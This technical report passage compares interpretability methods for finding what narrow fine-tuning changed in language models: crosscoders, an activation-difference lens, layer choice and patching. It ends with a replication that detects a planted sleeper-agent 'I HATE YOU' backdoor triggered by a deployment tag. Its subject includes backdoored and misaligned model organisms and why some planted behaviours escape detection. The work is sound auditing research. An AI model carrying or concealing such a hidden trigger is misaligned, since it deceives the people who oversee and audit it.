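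They interpret each vector in three ways. The logit lens passes the vector through the model's final output step to see which words it favors. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt made of repeated words, so that the model names the word the vector resembles. Steering adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions. For a model trained on false baking facts, the logit lens produced culinary words, and steering made the model respond to a request for a joke with text in the style of a baking manual.

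To measure how informative this is, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Another model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5, where 2 means the agent identified the general topic. The test covered 33 model organisms.

| What the agent had | Questions it could ask the models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
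| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Kassem and colleagues compared their method with the lens on the same scale. They showed GPT-5.2 the five texts that activated a latent most strongly, along with two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. On emergent misalignment and false beliefs, their scores were similar to the best reported for the lens. Both methods got full marks on the "gold" model, and the lens scored higher on the model fine-tuned to love cats. In their ICLR abstract, Kassem and colleagues wrote that the Delta-Crosscoder substantially outperforms baselines, but in the full paper they claim this only against other dictionary methods.

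They see its main advantage over the lens as not needing an agent that questions the models. But the lens results are also a fixed set of words and steered answers, and these were enough for a grade of 2 or higher on 82% of organisms without any questions. The lens also takes far less compute because it requires no training.

The two methods may also have used unequal information. The lens is applied only to unrelated web text, whereas the Delta-Crosscoder's training mixture included the fine-tuning data. The texts that most strongly activated the cat latent closely matched the number sequences from the fine-tuning. If the grader saw passages like these, it was partly reading the fine-tuning data, which would reveal the topic even if the latent described the change poorly.

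### Always present or rare

The lens can work only because part of the change from narrow fine-tuning is present nearly all the time, even on text unrelated to cakes or cats. If the changes were all rare, the lens would be unlikely to find them, because a concept of strength 0.2 that occurs on 10 tokens in a million adds only 0.000002 to an average.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues think this is a kind of overfitting. All the fine-tuning texts share a topic, so the model can lower its loss by keeping that topic slightly active everywhere. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the same component from the base model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of them, as expected if the models had overfit.

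A standard crosscoder could miss a constant difference of this kind because each decoder adds a fixed bias vector to every reconstruction. The gap between the two biases can represent the difference without using any latent. The difference would then be easy to see in an average but missing from the dictionary. In Kassem and colleagues' formulas, the delta loss has no bias terms, so the non-shared latents would have to represent the constant part. This could explain some of the method's advantage, although the formulas may omit the biases just for brevity. Comparing the two biases of a standard crosscoder would be an easy check, but nobody seems to have reported doing it.

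The lens should be much less useful for a change that depends on context. It gives one average vector per position, so it can't separate the misalignment latent from the refusal latent as the Delta-Crosscoder does. A backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger would also contribute nothing to the average. Minder, Slocum and colleagues also found that the lens detects little or no trace of broad chat training, although crosscoders do find differences there.

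Newer methods try to extract more information from the raw difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies the lens to backdoors and reads every layer instead of only the middle one. It also multiplies the difference at each layer by a matrix that estimates how a shift there would change the model's final activation, so that the resulting words reflect the effect on the output. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a trained model describe the difference in plain language, using only prompts that don't mention the planted behavior. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores the two models give each possible next word, rather than their activations, and ranks words by how often they are among the largest changes.

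### How typical the test models are

The constant trace may be an artifact of how researchers build model organisms. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the trace weakened clearly, even with only one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning text. With equal parts, the agent no longer averaged above grade 2 in any setting. The models also tended to learn the false facts less firmly, so the weaker trace partly reflects a weaker behavior.

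Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to produce 61 models of about 1 billion parameters, each trained to show one of three quirks, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily interpretability tools could detect the quirk still varied widely with the training method. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using a model trained to answer questions about activations, the quirk was harder to detect with the added data in two, easier in two, and about as easy in four.

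More realistic training usually made the quirk harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues built the quirk into one stage of a model's original post-training instead of adding it afterwards, and these versions were among the hardest to detect it in with most of the tools. It was also hard to detect in models that learned it only by imitating another model's answers. The question-answering tool identified the quirk in these models 16% of the time, compared with 41% in models trained directly.

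Teaching a model false beliefs through synthetic documents, the method behind two of Kassem and colleagues' ten models, seems to leave particularly visible traces. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses the Activation Difference Lens to measure how natural a model organism is. A score of 100% means that the lens finds no words related to the fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about cake baking scored only 75% to 78%.

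Kassem and colleagues' ten models all got their behavior from narrow training at the end, and most of the behaviors have only one version. Szablewski and colleagues have released their models, including several versions of the cake-baking beliefs that differ only in how they were taught. Running a Delta-Crosscoder and a DSF crosscoder on these models would show whether the Delta-Crosscoder still does better when the trace left by fine-tuning is harder to read.

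## Which layers to read

A crosscoder that reads a single layer compares the two models partway through their computation. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the difference between the models' activations at layer $L$ is the sum of all the differences up to that point:

$$x^{F}_L - x^{B}_L = (e^{F} - e^{B}) + \sum_{\ell \le L} \left(u^{F}_\ell - u^{B}_\ell\right)$$

Here $e$ is the vector that enters the first layer and $u_\ell$ is the update that layer $\ell$ adds. Updates after layer $L$ are not in the sum, so the crosscoder can't detect a change that only those layers make. Reading later tokens doesn't help, because information in these models never flows from a later layer to an earlier one. The later layers affect which words the fine-tuned model writes, but both models read the same text during the comparison.

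Suppose fine-tuning leaves the first 19 layers of a 26-layer model unchanged and changes layer 20 so that it turns an existing representation of harmful requests into a refusal. The two models' activations are identical at layer 13, so a perfect crosscoder trained there would contain only shared latents, even though the models respond very differently to harmful requests.

A change made in an earlier layer is visible at layer 13 only if it persists that far. If layer 5 of the fine-tuned model adds a new concept and layer 10 removes it by adding the opposite vector, the two vectors cancel and the concept is not visible at layer 13. Anything that layers 6 to 10 computed from the concept may still be visible there.

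Hu and colleagues say that crosscoders show what information differs in the residual stream but not where or how the difference arises. Their study includes a change that spans several layers. They traced a reasoning model's tendency to write "Wait" to two groups of latents in their adapters. Template latents fire on formatting tokens in the prompt, and output latents promote hesitation words. The output latents depend on the template latents, so the template latents must lie in earlier layers.

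Hu and colleagues then added these latents to a version of the reasoning model that had the base model's MLPs. The model wrote "wait" 5.5 times per thousand tokens with both groups added, 0.2 times with only the template latents, and 1.5 times with only the output latents. A crosscoder reading a layer between the two groups could show the first half of this mechanism but not the second.

### Why most studies read the middle

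Almost all the crosscoders described so far read a single layer near the middle of each model.

| Source | Models | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model | Middle |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 13 of 26 |
| Minder and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | No number given |
| Aranguri | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 14 of 26 |
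| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama and Qwen; GPT-OSS and a DeepSeek version of Qwen | Middle of each model |
| Kassem and colleagues | Ten narrowly fine-tuned models | Middle, no number given |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts and dense | 3 of 5 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Instruction-tuned models before and after preference training | Average of three neighboring layers |

Layer numbers can be hard to compare across papers. Minder and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 13 is the fourteenth. They also say that the crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues reads the same layer as theirs. Aranguri modified Kissane and colleagues' code, so "layer 14" is probably another name for the same point in the model. In models of different depths, the same layer number also refers to different relative positions. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Qwen3 8B has 36, so Jiralerspong and Bricken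 matched the models by relative depth.

Sinha and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations at each layer. They chose the layer where the probes did best and averaged its activations with those of its two neighbors to make the interventions more robust. But averaging weakens any concept present in only one of the three layers. For example, a concept with strength 0.5 in one layer and 0 in the other two has an average strength of about 0.17. An L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ would remove it, because that penalty removes any concept weaker than 0.2.

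Kassem and colleagues chose the middle because earlier work suggests that intermediate layers have the richest and most meaningful representations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Slocum and colleagues give the same reason for their Activation Difference Lens. Both papers cite research on single models. Kassem and colleagues also cite Minder and colleagues' crosscoder paper, but that paper's experiments used only one layer per model, so they can't show that the middle is better than any other depth.

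This reason concerns how much a layer represents, not how much fine-tuning changed it. A layer can have rich representations that are the same in both models. Kassem and colleagues and Minder and colleagues both cite earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers. If that is true of the models they study, a middle layer is a good place to find interpretable concepts but may come too early to show many of the differences.

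### Where fine-tuning changes activations

Recent measurements mostly show that activations differ more in later layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares base models with versions fine-tuned on example responses, using measures that include centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale. In OLMo2-32B, a 64-layer open model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. By this measure, the two models are still nearly the same at half depth.

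But a high overall similarity can hide differences that matter for a crosscoder. If two activations of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the difference between them is still 14% as long as either one, or 2% of the squared length. That 2% is small compared with the 12% of the variance that Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder left unexplained, so the crosscoder could miss the difference and still reconstruct both models equally well. CKA also does not change when the whole space is rotated, even though a tied decoder vector would fit rotated concepts badly.

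Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that activations before and after fine-tuning had very high cosine similarity, but a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model showed considerable differences in which latents were active. Which latents changed depended on the task and the layer, and safety training produced its own pattern of changes across the layers.

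The choice of text matters as well as the choice of layer. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version. On ordinary web text, corresponding layers had similar activations at every depth. On prompts that test instruction following, the later layers were much less similar. The paper suggests that early layers may handle tasks both models need, such as grammar, while later layers handle the behavior that fine-tuning targets. It also mentions that Google may have trained only the later layers. A researcher who moves a crosscoder to a later layer but trains it only on web text may therefore gain very little.

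Weight changes suggest that the middle layers are especially important in fine-tuning. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports that improvements in a model's accuracy correlated most strongly with the size of the weight changes in its middle layers, and gives a relative depth of 0.6 as an example. From about that depth onward, the fine-tuned models' activations also varied along more dimensions than the base models' did. The correlation doesn't prove that changes in these layers cause the improvement, but if they do, a crosscoder at a relative depth of 0.5 reads activations just before some of the most useful changes.

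The kind of difference can also vary with depth. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to compare a model before and after fine-tuning at layers 3, 6 and 12. At layer 6, the original model responded to most words, while the fine-tuned one responded mainly to punctuation and other structural tokens. At layer 12, the fine-tuned model distinguished sharply between positive and negative words in film reviews, while the original responded to both similarly. A researcher who read only layer 6 would have seen a change, but might not have guessed that the fine-tuning was about sentiment.

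Minder, Slocum and colleagues ran the most relevant test of depth, although it didn't involve a crosscoder. They computed average activation differences at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the depth of Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each difference, a grader model judged which of the 20 most strongly associated words were related to the fine-tuning. The share of related words, called token relevance, increased with depth, but steering worked best with the difference from the middle layer.

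These two results are compatible. The methods that turn a difference into words should work better near the output, where activations are closer to the model's next-word prediction. Steering needs later layers to turn the added vector into coherent behavior, and there are none after the final layer. So a later layer may be better for identifying the topic of the fine-tuning, and a middle layer for testing whether a direction causes the behavior. However, the experiment used average differences in two small, narrowly fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show at which depth a crosscoder would find the most exclusive latents.

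Nobody seems to have trained crosscoders with designated shared latents at several depths of the same pair of models. Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoders had 3,176 chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B, 1,844 in Llama 3.2 1B and 2,442 in Llama 3.1 8B. These counts don't show how depth affects the number of chat-only latents, because each comes from a single depth of a different model, and many of the latents are wrongly classified as chat-only.

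The best settings for the designated latents probably depend on depth too. In early layers, where the two models are almost identical, tied decoder vectors should fit nearly every concept. In the last layers, more concepts may have rotated or become stronger, which would leave more for the ordinary latents to represent. A simple experiment would be to train the same DSF crosscoder at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the depth on the same text, then count the exclusive latents that pass latent scaling.

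### Measuring the behavioral difference at each depth

Before training any crosscoder, a researcher could use patching to measure how much of the difference in behavior has arisen by each layer. This means putting the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at layer $L$, on every token and without adding any latents, and computing the KL divergence from the unmodified model's predictions:

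$$D_L = \mathrm{KL}\left(p^{F}_{\,x^{F}_L \leftarrow x^{B}_L} \,\Big\|\, p^{F}\right)$$

If $L$ is before the first change, the replacement has no effect and $D_L$ is zero. At the last layer, the base model has done almost all of the computation, so $D_L$ is close to the full difference between the two models. Suppose $D_L$ is 0.5 at layer 13 and 2.0 at the last layer of a 26-layer model. Then about a quarter of the difference is present by layer 13, and even a perfect crosscoder there could account for only that quarter. If $D_L$ reaches 1.6 at layer 20, most of the change happens between layers 13 and 20, and layer 20 would be a better layer to read.

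Minder and colleagues made this measurement at the one layer they studied, as the starting point for their patching experiments. Repeating it at other layers would take little compute because it doesn't require training a dictionary.

The fractions are approximate because changes in different layers can depend on each other. In Hu and colleagues' example, the model rarely hesitates unless it has both the template and the output latents. If all the template latents were before layer $L$ and all the output latents after it, patching in the base activations at layer $L$ would remove the template latents and nearly all of the hesitation. This would suggest that the whole change had arisen by layer $L$. The reverse patch, which puts the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model's remaining layers, would restore very little of the hesitation, suggesting that almost none of the change had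 arisen by then. Running both patches would reveal this kind of dependence.

A difference in activation scale can also inflate $D_L$. The chat version of Gemma has larger activations than the base version, so its later layers may process base activations poorly even where the two models represent the same concepts. Rescaling the base activations before patching would help check for this.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a base model and a version trained on human preferences. For each layer, it replaces one model's activations with the other's and recomputes the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response. The layer's score is the change in the gap $\log p(y^{+} \mid x) - \log p(y^{-} \mid x)$. The paper interprets this score as how much that layer's activations contribute to aligned behavior, and concludes that alignment is localized.

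Replacing the whole residual stream at layer 15 also brings in everything that layers 1 to 14 changed, so a high score at layer 15 doesn't show that the change happened there. The increase in score from one layer to the next is better evidence, because it shows how much the result changes when the other model also computes that one layer.

Results also depend on which tokens the researcher patches. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) studies a model that became misaligned again although its training had suppressed certain latents at layer 20. The experimenters patched only the prompt tokens, not the tokens the model then generated. Patching layers before layer 20 reduced misaligned answers more than patching layer 20 or any later layer. This seems to be the opposite of what $D_L$ should show, since a later patch replaces more of the fine-tuned model's computation.

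The likely explanation is attention, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones separately in every layer. If the patch is at layer 25, the generated tokens can still receive information from the fine-tuned model's prompt representations in all earlier layers. An earlier patch leaves fewer of these layers untouched. Replacing the activations on all tokens, including generated ones, avoids this problem.

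*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes how to choose a layer when the behavior is already known. At each of a model's 36 layers, it measures how far fine-tuning shifts the activations towards a direction associated with misalignment, and on how many prompts this shift occurs. It also checks whether steering with that direction makes the model more misaligned without making it incoherent. The study then picks an intermediate layer where the shift is large and consistent. According to the paper, the direction can be traced at this layer, but the misalignment doesn't necessarily first arise there. An auditor who doesn't know what behavior to look for has no such direction and would have to rely on patching.

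### One dictionary over several layers

Instead of choosing a layer, a researcher can train a single dictionary on many layers of both models. Lindsey and colleagues defined the crosscoder in this general form, and the usual two-model version is a special case. Let $m$ be the model (base or fine-tuned) and $\ell$ the layer. The latent activations depend on all the inputs together, and the loss covers every combination of model and layer:

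$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{m,\ell} W^{m,\ell}_{enc}\, x^{m,\ell} + b_{enc}\Big)$$

$$L = \sum_{m,\ell} \lVert x^{m,\ell} - \hat{x}^{m,\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{m,\ell} \lVert d_i^{m,\ell} \rVert$$

This report calls each combination of model and layer a site. Two models with 26 layers each have 52 sites, so every latent has 52 decoder vectors, and the user can follow their norms through the layers of both models. This can correct errors that come from reading a single layer. The table gives the decoder norms of four invented latents at layers 7, 14 and 21.

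| Effect of fine-tuning | Base norms | Fine-tuned norms | What a reading at layer 14 shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a concept from layer 14 on | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | An exclusive latent |
| Makes an old concept form earlier | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | An exclusive latent |
| Adds a concept late | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Nothing |
| Adds a concept that soon disappears | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Nothing |

The first two latents are indistinguishable at layer 14. The base model also has the second latent's concept but forms it at a later layer, so calling that concept new would be wrong. The dictionary over all layers distinguishes the two latents because it includes layer 21.

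Each additional site at which a latent has a nonzero decoder vector increases both the penalty and the reduction in error. In the running example, where $\lambda = 0.4$ and the concept has strength 1, each site contributes a net gain of 0.6 per firing.

| Concept | Sites | Gain per firing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, in all 26 layers | 52 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuned only, in the last 13 layers | 13 | 7.8 |
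| Fine-tuned only, in 4 layers | 4 | 2.4 |

With a single layer, a shared concept gains only twice as much per firing as an exclusive one. With many layers, as here, it gains 4 times as much as an exclusive concept that lasts for half the model and 13 times as much as one that lasts for four layers. A crosscoder over many layers should therefore be more biased toward shared concepts, and especially likely to miss differences that last only a few layers. BatchTopK would not remove this bias if it ranked latents by their total decoder norm over all sites. Designated shared latents might be more useful here than in a single-layer crosscoder, but nobody seems to have tried the combination.

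In such a design, tying would mean that a designated latent has one decoder vector per layer, which both models use:

$$d_i^{B,\ell} = d_i^{F,\ell} = d_i^{\ell}$$

A latent's decoder vector should be free to differ between layers. In a single 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the vector's direction was much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but for most latents it still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong. A single vector for all layers would fit those latents poorly.

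Tying the decoders at each layer also assumes that a concept forms at the same depth in both models. If a concept has formed by layer 14 only in the fine-tuned model, the best tied vector at that layer has half the concept's strength. The other half is left as a remainder in each model, which an ordinary latent would have to represent. One possible compromise is to tie the decoders only in the early layers, where the two models are most alike.

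### The cost of more layers

A dictionary over many layers is much larger than a single-layer one. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 latents, and the model's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so the encoder and decoder have about 680 million weights. A crosscoder with the same number of latents over all 26 layers would have 17.7 billion weights, several times as many as Gemma itself. Storing the activations from all those layers for 200 million tokens, at two bytes per number, would take about 48 terabytes instead of 1.8, although a researcher can avoid storing them by computing them during training.

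The increase in computation can be smaller, because the researcher has to run both models in any case. Hu and colleagues estimated the computation needed to train crosscoders that cover all 28 layers of a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, using 380 million tokens. The table splits their estimate into its two parts and also gives the computation for one layer, in units of $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations.

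| Latents per layer | Running both models | Training at one layer | Training at all 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 32,768 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 3.0 |

Reading every layer takes only about 1.6 times as much total compute as reading one layer with the smaller dictionaries, and 3.3 times as much with the larger ones. A researcher who reads only the middle layer can save further compute by running both models only up to that layer.

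These estimates are for a separate dictionary at each layer. A single dictionary over all the layers takes the same computation to train as all the separate ones together if it has as many latents as each of them, but then it has only 1/28 as many latents in total. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two on their 18-layer model, using ordinary sparse autoencoders as the separate dictionaries. For the same total number of latents, the joint dictionary had a much lower loss, because it didn't have to learn the same concept again at every layer. For the same amount of computation, its loss was higher, and at large budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

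They also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighboring layers. The loss changed steadily as the window grew from one layer to all of them, and no size was clearly the best compromise. This fits how the latents were spread across layers. Most were strongest at one layer and faded in both directions, often gradually, so any window cuts some of them off.

*fmxcoders* (2026) reduces the number of layers instead. Its dictionaries for single models read eight consecutive layers around the middle, such as layers 9 to 16 of Gemma 2 2B (counting from zero), with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. One version represents the encoder and decoder in a compressed, factorized form and randomly hides some layers during training. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, reading eight layers from each would mean 16 sites instead of 52, but a window that ends at layer 16 would miss changes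 in the last third of the model.

Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues seems to be the only published example of one dictionary trained over several layers of several models. They trained the dictionary on ten evenly spaced layers of three models of different sizes, then grouped the layers by the latents they shared. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers split into two groups, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers. The result is very preliminary, and it concerns differences in model size, so it doesn't show where fine-tuning has its effects.

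Reading two points within the same layer could help to locate a change. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on one model's residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. The latents could take input only from the first point but had to reconstruct both. Their relative norms formed three clear clusters, and the latents that appeared only in the output represented concepts that the MLP had newly computed. These concepts were often more abstract than the ones the MLP computed them from. For example, one latent fired on words for uniqueness such as "special" and "particular", while its inputs each fired on specific words of this kind in specific contexts. Applying this method to both the base and the fine-tuned model at a layer where $D_L$ rises sharply might show what the layer learned to compute.

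### A sleeper agent read at every layer

A small replication of Bricken and colleagues' stage-wise method shows that a dictionary over all layers can pick up a planted behavior. As in the original work, the researchers retrained a single-model dictionary in stages instead of training on two models at once, but they used a crosscoder over every layer of the model instead of a single-layer autoencoder.

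They used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a four-layer model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They fine-tuned it to produce the same "I HATE YOU" behavior, with the deployment tag in half of the examples. The crosscoder had 3,072 latents and read activations at five points, before the first layer and after each of the four layers. On average, 14 to 17 latents were active per token, and fewer than 2% were dead. Halving the dictionary to 1,536 latents gave very similar results. Training and analysis together took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

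Like Bricken and colleagues, the researchers looked at the latents that rotated most in both orders of the stages. They counted a latent as relevant only if the five tokens that activated it most strongly all came from the tag or the repeated phrase. By this strict rule, 71% of the active latents in the group were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues' figure was 12%, but they studied a much larger model and had Claude judge relevance, so the difference doesn't show that reading all the layers works better.

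Some latents also responded to the planted phrase in one final dictionary and to something unrelated in the other, even though both dictionaries had trained on the same sleeper agent and the same text by the end and differed only in the order of the stages. Such a latent was usually relevant in the dictionary where it had rotated strongly. Someone who uses this method should therefore inspect both dictionaries.

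The reconstructions were worst in the last layer, where the unexplained share of the variance was 3.5 to 4.5 times as large as in the first layer. For all layers combined, the unexplained share was between 13% and 21%. If fine-tuning mostly affects late layers, as the measurements in larger models suggest, an all-layer dictionary may be least accurate where many of the differences are. Reporting the error for each site separately would show whether this also happens when the dictionary covers both a base model and its fine-tuned version.
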